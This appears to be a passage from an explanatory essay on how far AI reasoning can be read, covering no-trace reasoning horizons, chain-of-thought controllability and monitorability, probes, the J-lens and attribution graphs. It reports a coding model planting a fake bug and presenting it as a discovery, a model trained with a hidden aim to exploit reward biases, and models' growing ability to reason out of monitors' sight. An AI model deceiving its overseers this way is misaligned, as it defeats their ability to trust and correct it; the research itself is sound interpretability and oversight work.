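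In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results on maths problems for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models AISI had tested earlier solved problems estimated to take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

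*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks from an existing suite, Think Fast, and confirmed that it produced no reasoning tokens. These are some of its scores, in per cent, beside those of an earlier OpenAI model:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
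|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. Its success rate fell so little that its horizon, the task length at which success falls to half, was hard to estimate. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. With only three imaginary sets, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the central estimate was 43 minutes. When they instead left out the sets that Astra had mastered, it was 9 minutes. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared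 with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, whose interval runs from under a minute to about an hour.

A commenter objected that the data didn't support the assumed failures, since the fitted curve hadn't predicted them. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative once a model passes nearly everything, and that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles. Some such assumption seems reasonable, because Astra probably couldn't do four days of work without writing out its reasoning. But the horizon then depends heavily on how many imaginary sets the researchers add.

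The estimate for competition maths, which did not rely on imaginary tasks, was 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. AISI's 40 minutes is near the top of that range, and the researchers also cite an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain, but there is little doubt that horizons have risen a lot since GPT-5.5, at least in maths. The rise also came earlier than the same researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

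Astra can have a horizon of 19 minutes and still fail some shorter problems. The fitted curve is shallow, with *s* at about 0.55, and implies that Astra fails one in five problems that take a person a minute and a half and solves about one in five that take three hours.

The time a person needs for a task is also a rough substitute for the number of serial steps in the argument about layers. A person may spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recalls from its training. A model can also do many things in parallel within one pass. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points. Meaningless filler had similarly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with factual questions. The numbers gave Astra more places to compute in parallel, but they couldn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. So some of what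 the horizon measures is parallel work, which the fixed number of layers doesn't rule out.

### Controlling what the trace contains

Controllability is a model's ability to shape its trace on instruction, which is different from the ability to leave reasoning out. OpenAI measured it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) by combining questions from five existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instructions.

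Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The traces often contained remarks about failing to comply, followed by further failures. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning lowered the score. Reinforcement learning also lowered it in the case OpenAI examined, where training on maths cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI considered the low scores encouraging, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise it either. It added that nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

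They had risen sharply by September. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the results from the system card, or safety test document, for OpenAI's Astra. The results cover traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes each trace has 50 sentences, the instruction applies to every sentence, and each sentence has the same independent chance of a slip.

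| Model | Traces that complied | Implied slips per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% |

If the instructions work roughly this way, fewer lapses would be enough to explain the rise from 1.7% to 60.9%, without any new kind of ability. This would also explain why length matters so much. At one slip per hundred sentences, Astra would have less than a 1% chance of following the instruction throughout a trace ten times as long. According to 凤凰网, recent models in AISI's tests were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

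Long traces score lower, so a model could look more controllable just because it writes less. Comparing traces of similar length corrects for most of this effect, but perhaps not all of it, because a model that writes little will reach 750 tokens only on harder questions. That difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Sol and Astra.

In all these tests, the model follows instructions about what to do with its trace, so the results show what it can do when asked. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, according to 凤凰网.

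### How training changes the trace

Developers also use traces to watch what AI agents are doing, so they track monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. They also found that longer traces were more informative and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability.

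Nine months later, OpenAI's system card for Astra described a "substantial decrease" in how much an observer could learn from the trace, as The Stack reports. OpenAI said it had found no sign of Astra hiding a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the problem might largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. One would expect this pattern from the argument from necessity. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the decline continued in some tests of the next version. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

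OpenAI looked for causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. The study follows two quantities, the ability to reason without writing and controllability, through the stages of building a model. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does so. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

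perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing their reasoning down. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability.

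The finding about perplexity is the most troubling for keeping traces informative, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. A developer could choose not to adopt a new architecture, but is unlikely to stop making its models better at predicting text. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability may depend on the kind of training. OpenAI's finding seems to contradict the March result for OLMo, but OpenAI says only that reinforcement learning *can* raise controllability, and the March result came from one small model trained only on maths.

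OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without writing, and it may never control what its trace says unless asked, even if it is able to. Still, OpenAI expects traces to become less informative as models become more capable.

Checking a model's reasoning can change what it writes if developers use the checks as a reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for valid steps, a certain style or a shorter trace may make the trace a less faithful record of how the model decides. A process reward model can thus make a trace more valid but less faithful. They don't rule the method out, since it might also teach models to reason in safer ways. Using the same verifier only to check finished traces avoids the problem, as long as its verdicts don't influence training.

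Publishing raw traces would also give companies a reason to train models to write presentable ones. For this reason, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend publishing them. Without publication, however, outsiders can't check the original text.

### Computation that loops inside the model

A model's fixed number of layers limits how much it can reason without writing anything down. A developer can raise that limit by running some of the layers more than once before the model writes its next token. If a model has 100 layers and runs the middle 40 five times, a result can pass through 60 + 5 × 40 = 260 layers with nothing written down. Other designs feed the numbers from the top layer back into the bottom layer in place of a token, so a model could in principle reason indefinitely without producing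 a word. Critics call this opaque recurrence because the intermediate results are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

Astra set off a public dispute about unwritten reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning (TNW, 2026). Press reports then claimed that OpenAI might have accepted less visibility into the model's reasoning in exchange for greater capability. OpenAI did not confirm this, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". OpenAI does acknowledge in the system card that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models, in a passage quoted in the critical review *Astra is hard to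 monitor*.

Both sides accept that architecture matters. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which suggests that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting an architecture without it, and record the decision in the system card. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing. It is still unclear whether OpenAI gave up some visible reasoning to make Astra more capable. Astra's horizon could have risen because of a change in architecture, better pretraining or both, and the test scores don't show which.

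Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, proposed that companies regularly report how far their architectures allow models to reason, or agents to communicate, outside the text, and have outsiders verify those reports. That would address the dispute over Astra more directly than more tests would. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for serial work until methods for studying a model's internals offer similar insight. "Other things being equal" still lets a company choose looping if it makes the model better, which is the case that worries the critics.

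### What a reader can still check

A reader can't check a fact or step in the text if the model never wrote it down. If a model is asked whether 91 is prime and answers only "no", a splitter has no claims to extract and a step verifier has no steps to score. The reader can still ask for a proof, and the model may reply that 7 times 13 is 91, which settles the question. Similarly, a model that solves an olympiad problem without writing out its reasoning can produce a proof later, and Lean can check it.

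The later proof justifies the answer, but the model wrote it in a new computation that already had the answer as input, so the proof may be unrelated to how the model found the answer. This matters more in subjects that don't allow proofs. A reader who asks for reasons afterwards may get ones the model selected to support a conclusion it had already given, or ones it made up, as models often did when asked why Einstein was missing from their lists.

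Shorter traces can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model writes down 20 claims in reaching an answer and 4 of them are false, so its factual precision is 80%. Its successor relies on the same 20 claims but writes down only 10, all of them true. Its precision is 100%, although it still relies on the same 4 false claims. Anyone comparing the traces of an older and a newer model needs to know how much of its reasoning each one wrote down.

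## Reading truth, error and commitment from the model's internal states

Reasoning that a model leaves out of its trace still takes place in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Whoever runs the model can record them and train a simple program to detect specific things, such as whether a date the model has just written is likely to be wrong. Customers of closed models can't do this because they receive only text.

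### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one that detects wrong dates, researchers first have the model write many texts that mention dates. At the last token of each date, they record the activations at one chosen layer, which gives a list *h* of several thousand numbers. They then look up every date and label it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probe turns *h* into a probability that the date is wrong:

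*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *w*·*h* is the sum of each number times its weight. The constant *b* shifts this total, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if *h* were just (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.2, 0.4, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and *p* would be about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make *p* as high as possible for wrong dates and as low as possible for right ones.

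The last stage is to test the probe on dates that weren't in the training texts. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by luck, so its accuracy on those examples means little. The test should also cover new subjects, because if most of the wrong dates in the training texts were about medieval kings, the probe may have learned to detect medieval kings rather than wrong dates.

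Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large network given the activations for "17 × 24" could work out 408 by itself. Its success wouldn't show that the model had done so.

### True, treated as true, or about to be right

What a probe detects depends on its labels, and three kinds of label are easy to confuse. Take the sentence "The Wall fell in 1991, I think", from the trace that later corrected the date and gave the right answer of 20 years. The activations at "1991" could get any of these labels:

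| Question | Where the label comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | an encyclopedia | no |
| Does the model treat it as true? | what the model does with it | yes for now, since it goes on to calculate 22 years |
| Will the final answer be right? | the reference answer | yes |

The second label is the hardest to get because researchers can't look it up and have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Most train on one of the other two labels instead.

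A probe trained on true and false statements can tell them apart only where the model's activations differ. If a model has learned a common misconception, its activations for that claim will probably resemble those for claims it has right, and the probe will label the misconception true. The probe is therefore better at catching guesses than confident mistakes. Checking claims by web search doesn't have this weakness, but it is slower and costs more.

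### Invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They collected long, detailed answers from five models and had Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, mark each name, date, place and citation as supported or not. Items the search couldn't settle counted as invented. The main probes read activations about 95% of the way through the network. An item's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only some of the tokens, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

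The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table also shows what share of the invented items each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. Semantic entropy, the method used for comparison, has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The model is Llama 3.3 70B.

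| Test set | Linear probe: AUC | Linear probe: caught | Semantic entropy: AUC | Semantic entropy: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 65% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 65% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Short quiz answers | 0.95 | 86% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Maths solutions | 0.86 | 69% | 0.79 | 40% |

The medical and maths questions came from benchmarks that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The maths test had no invented names to find, so the researchers used the highest score in each solution to predict whether its answer was wrong.

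The linear probe would still raise many false alarms at this accuracy. In a text with 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, it would flag about six of the invented ones and nine of the real ones. Adding small trainable parts to the model's own layers raised the AUC on long factual answers to 0.90, but this changes the model, so the result is weaker evidence about what the original model represented. In a test of short factual questions, the researchers stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing its errors meaningfully in this way also eliminated about half of its correct answers.

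The labels also limit the results. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The system also counted unsettled items as invented, so a probe trained on its labels may partly learn to detect obscure subjects. Some errors contain no invented item, as in "Rutherford Hayes was president when Bell patented the telephone", where all the names are real.

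A probe trained on one model also worked when that model processed text generated by another, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better throughout, and every probe did worse on text generated by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that small models haven't learned some of the facts that appear in larger models' text. On that interpretation, the probe measures how plausible a statement is given what the model processing it has learned, which helps explain why the probe also works on other models' text.

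### Whether an answer will be right

A reasoning model often reaches several answers before it settles on one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's activations show which of these answers are right. The researchers cut each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right from the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the piece. The probe could have a hidden layer, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe, but a linear probe was often good enough.

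Probes for six open models mostly had an AUC above 0.7 when tested on the kind of problem the probes were trained on. The best exceeded 0.9 on AIME competition problems. Stopping the trace once the probe was confident enough reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the models had often kept working after reaching a right answer.

Results on unfamiliar problems were mixed. These figures are for an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The first number is the AUC, and the second is the calibration error, which is the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are right.

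| Trained on | Grade-school maths | Competition maths (MATH) | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe worked almost as well when it was trained on one of the two easier maths sets and tested on the other. A probe trained on grade-school maths was barely better than guessing on logic puzzles. On AIME, probes trained on other datasets could still rank answers fairly well, but their probabilities were off by 25 to 31 points on average. A developer who used such a probe to stop the model at 90% confidence could not assume that about 90% of those answers would be correct.

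A probe could score above chance by detecting only how hard a problem is, so its accuracy doesn't by itself establish the title's claim that models "know" when they're right. Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on earlier paragraphs of each piece, before the model had reached its answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through and 79% at the end. The early signal could mostly reflect difficulty, but the rise near the end is harder to explain that way. Comparing the probe's scores on right and wrong answers to the same problem would separate difficulty from correctness.

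### Answers that arrive before the text does

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of that answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in a trace, they tried to determine the final answer by applying a probe to the activations so far, by making the model answer at once from the unfinished trace ("forced answering"), and by giving only the text to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named an answer if the text had indicated one.

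Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, probably because a single token in the middle of a long trace rarely contains the answer. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token and combines their activations. They trained it on MMLU questions, and it also worked on GPQA-Diamond. Further training on 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference.

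On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader of the text could name an answer. In one example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's eventual choice before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability stayed the same.

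On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over the trace, with a score of 0 meaning that they gained at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares rates, it would be 0 even if the probe stayed ahead by a constant amount, and on GPQA-Diamond the probe was still somewhat ahead.

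Model size also mattered. A question that is easy for a large model can be one that a small model has to work through. In a family of smaller models trained on R1's output, the smallest had 1.5 billion parameters. Predictions of its answers to MMLU questions were near chance at the start of the trace and became reliable only in the second half.

A model can still change its answer after a probe shows high confidence in it. On one Python question, R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe reached 90% for the resulting answer. Later in the trace, the text mentioned that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. Stopping the trace at 90% would have given the wrong answer. Checking a likely answer is useful if the result could change it, so some of the reasoning on MMLU may be checking that found no error.

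Boppana and colleagues looked for signs of this in remarks such as "wait". They write in their abstract that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost only in traces where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but their counts show a smaller difference. R1 had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps in MMLU traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in the others. The remarks also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift. A "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but it doesn't show when the model changed course.

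Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured timing step by step in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they estimated from the activations the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet (*c<sub>t</sub>* = 1) or not (*c<sub>t</sub>* = 0). For a trace of *T* steps:

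agreement = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> 1[the model is committed at step *t* exactly when *c<sub>t</sub>* = 1]

Agreement averaged 61.9%. It ranged from 70% to 81% on GPQA-Diamond and from 4% to 37% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. Both studies therefore find that the text and the internal state match fairly closely on hard science questions. Du and colleagues, who sampled continuations instead of looking at activations, found something similar in maths. Traces for AIME problems almost always had at least one step that changed the likely answer, while traces for easier problems had such a step less often.

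The low scores are harder to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, four models scored about 90% and the other five between 13% and 25%, with Qwen2.5's 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions in the high group and its 14-billion version in the low one. This split looks more like a measurement quirk than a difference in reasoning. The threshold is also low, because a model completely undecided between two answers gives each 50%. And the measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settled on a wrong answer at once and argued for it to the end could score 100%.

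Li and colleagues conclude that models most often settle on an answer and then continue writing. Their largest category of mismatch, 58.0% of the total, is steps in which the estimated probability hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps didn't change accuracy, which suggests that many were unnecessary. But a probability can be steady without being high, and only 1.4% of the mismatches were classified as cases in which the model had settled on the answer at least two steps before writing it.

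### Turning activations into words

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Other methods translate activations into words, so they can reveal things that researchers weren't looking for. The oldest of these, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into word probabilities, using the calculation the model normally applies to its last layer. Li and colleagues used it to estimate the probability of the answer. The logit lens works well in later layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the same numbers can mean different things.

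Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a tiny change in a layer's activations alters the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. For layer *ℓ*:

- *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = the average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub> over tokens *t*, tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards, and texts
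- word probabilities = softmax(*W* norm(*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*))

*W* is the matrix that the model uses to score words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later. The averaging picks out words that the activations generally favor, regardless of what comes next in this particular text. An earlier method, the tuned lens, learns to match the model's final output and tends to skip the intermediate steps.

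Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42 and then 49 in successively higher layers, although the model writes only 49. The researchers also asked Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The text a model writes can therefore be unrelated to a calculation it is doing at the same time.

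To test these readings, the researchers changed the activations behind them. They measured how much of the activation lay in the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. In 50 questions of this kind, exchanging the unspoken middle term produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the middle term worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number, which makes it less likely that the exchange works only because the direction for "spider" contains some "8".

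The lens can point to what a written trace leaves out. During a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything suggesting deception. An auditor could then inspect the code the model was adding. In another experiment, Sonnet chose between two values, and the researchers then made it begin its reply with the option it had rejected. It went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, while "BUT" ranked high in the lens.

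The researchers chose these cases because they were striking, and someone who reads long lists of words across many layers will sometimes find a story in them by chance. Better evidence comes from a model that other researchers had trained with a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers. The J-lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

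The method has one direction per token, so it handles multi-token concepts poorly, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few items available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues find many of that workspace's functions in the model but only some of its structure, and they take no position on subjective experience. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, likewise notes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

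### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can accurately read information that plays no part in the model's answer. Activations carry information about a text's language, style, line length and much else, and the model uses only some of it for any given task. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations while keeping the prompt the same and see whether the output changes.

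Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish, among other languages, and used the same exchange to replace "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted in the text. The lens had correctly shown the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, but the model's output depended on that representation in only some of them.

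A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens, so an empty reading doesn't mean the information is unused. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the directions for numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

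The researchers also split an ordinary probe into two parts. They built a probe direction for each unspoken middle term, such as "China", by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the terms. The first part was what a small set of J-lens directions could reproduce, and it accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the first part. A probe could therefore identify "China" very accurately from parts of the activations that hardly affect the answer.

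Interventions can also mislead, especially strong ones. Li and colleagues tested whether models used the signal they had measured by subtracting the direction *d* of the answer's token from the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*·*d*)*d*

Setting *α* = 1 removes the direction entirely. They tried strengths up to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. On one model's planning problems, that strength changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 cases. But at *α* = 10 the activations point away from the answer nine times as strongly as they had pointed towards it. Pushing that hard against a word will make the model less likely to write it, whether or not the model had settled on that word earlier.

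Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the same kind of test to decisions. They trained a linear probe that predicted whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. That alone might only mean that the prompt made the choice obvious. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The range suggests that some models depend on that direction much more than others. When the push reversed a decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice, although the researchers had caused it.

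## Tracing the computation behind a single step

A probe can show that a model's activations contain "Texas" while the model answers a question about Dallas, but not what produced "Texas" or what effect it had. An attribution graph maps these connections. It starts from one token the model is about to write and traces the computation back through the layers to the words of the prompt.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

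### Building the graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each token using many simple units called neurons. MLPs are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output. Its units, called features, greatly outnumber the neurons, but training penalises the transcoder for using many of them at once. Each feature can then specialise, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas or numbers ending in 6. For one layer:

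MLP(*x*) ≈ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>* + *b*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is how active feature *i* is on the input *x*, and it is zero for nearly all features. *d<sub>i</sub>* is the list of numbers that the feature adds to the output, and *b* is a constant. Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which a feature can also add to the outputs of later layers, so one feature can replace a string of near-copies in successive layers. The largest such version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

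The next stage is to run the model on a prompt, record the active features and put them in place of the MLPs. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the program adds the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. It also keeps the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one, exactly as the original model computed it. With attention fixed, the direct contribution of a source *s* to a target *t* is a simple product:

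*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a<sub>s</sub>* *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a target feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.8 and an error node contributes −0.3, the target receives 2.0 in total and becomes active if that passes its threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that one backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to a single target, and the program repeats this for each target in the graph.

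Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program removes the unimportant ones. It takes the absolute value of every link and scales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If *M* is the table of these scaled links, then

total influence = *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *M*² covers routes with two links, *M*³ those with three, and so on. A route with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features by reading passages in which each one is active, and group those that play the same part.

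The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activity of a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### What the graph leaves out

The stand-in produces exactly the original model's output on the chosen prompt, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. These nodes can hide most of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

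An attribution graph treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three lettered options. The graph linked its answer, "B", to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right option. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, so attribution graphs may be least informative on the kind of question researchers have used most to study faithfulness.

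A graph also includes only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher would need to know why those features were inactive, but the graph omits them unless the researcher adds them by hand.

Finally, the stand-in may reach the same output as the original model by a different route. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The differences grew with each further layer, so a short link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

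Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### A fact the model didn't write

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could have worked out the state first, or learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

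In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features for naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones. When the "capital" features were suppressed instead, the capital-naming features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed.

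Lindsey and colleagues then asked the same question about Oakland, recorded the features for California, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas question. The model answered "Sacramento". Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens was the same kind of test. The graph also shows where the middle term came from and what else contributed to the answer. Here it included a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using that association as well as the two-step route.

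A reader who sees only the answer "Austin" has no premise to check. The graph shows one, that Dallas is in Texas, and the experiment with California is good evidence that the model used it.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

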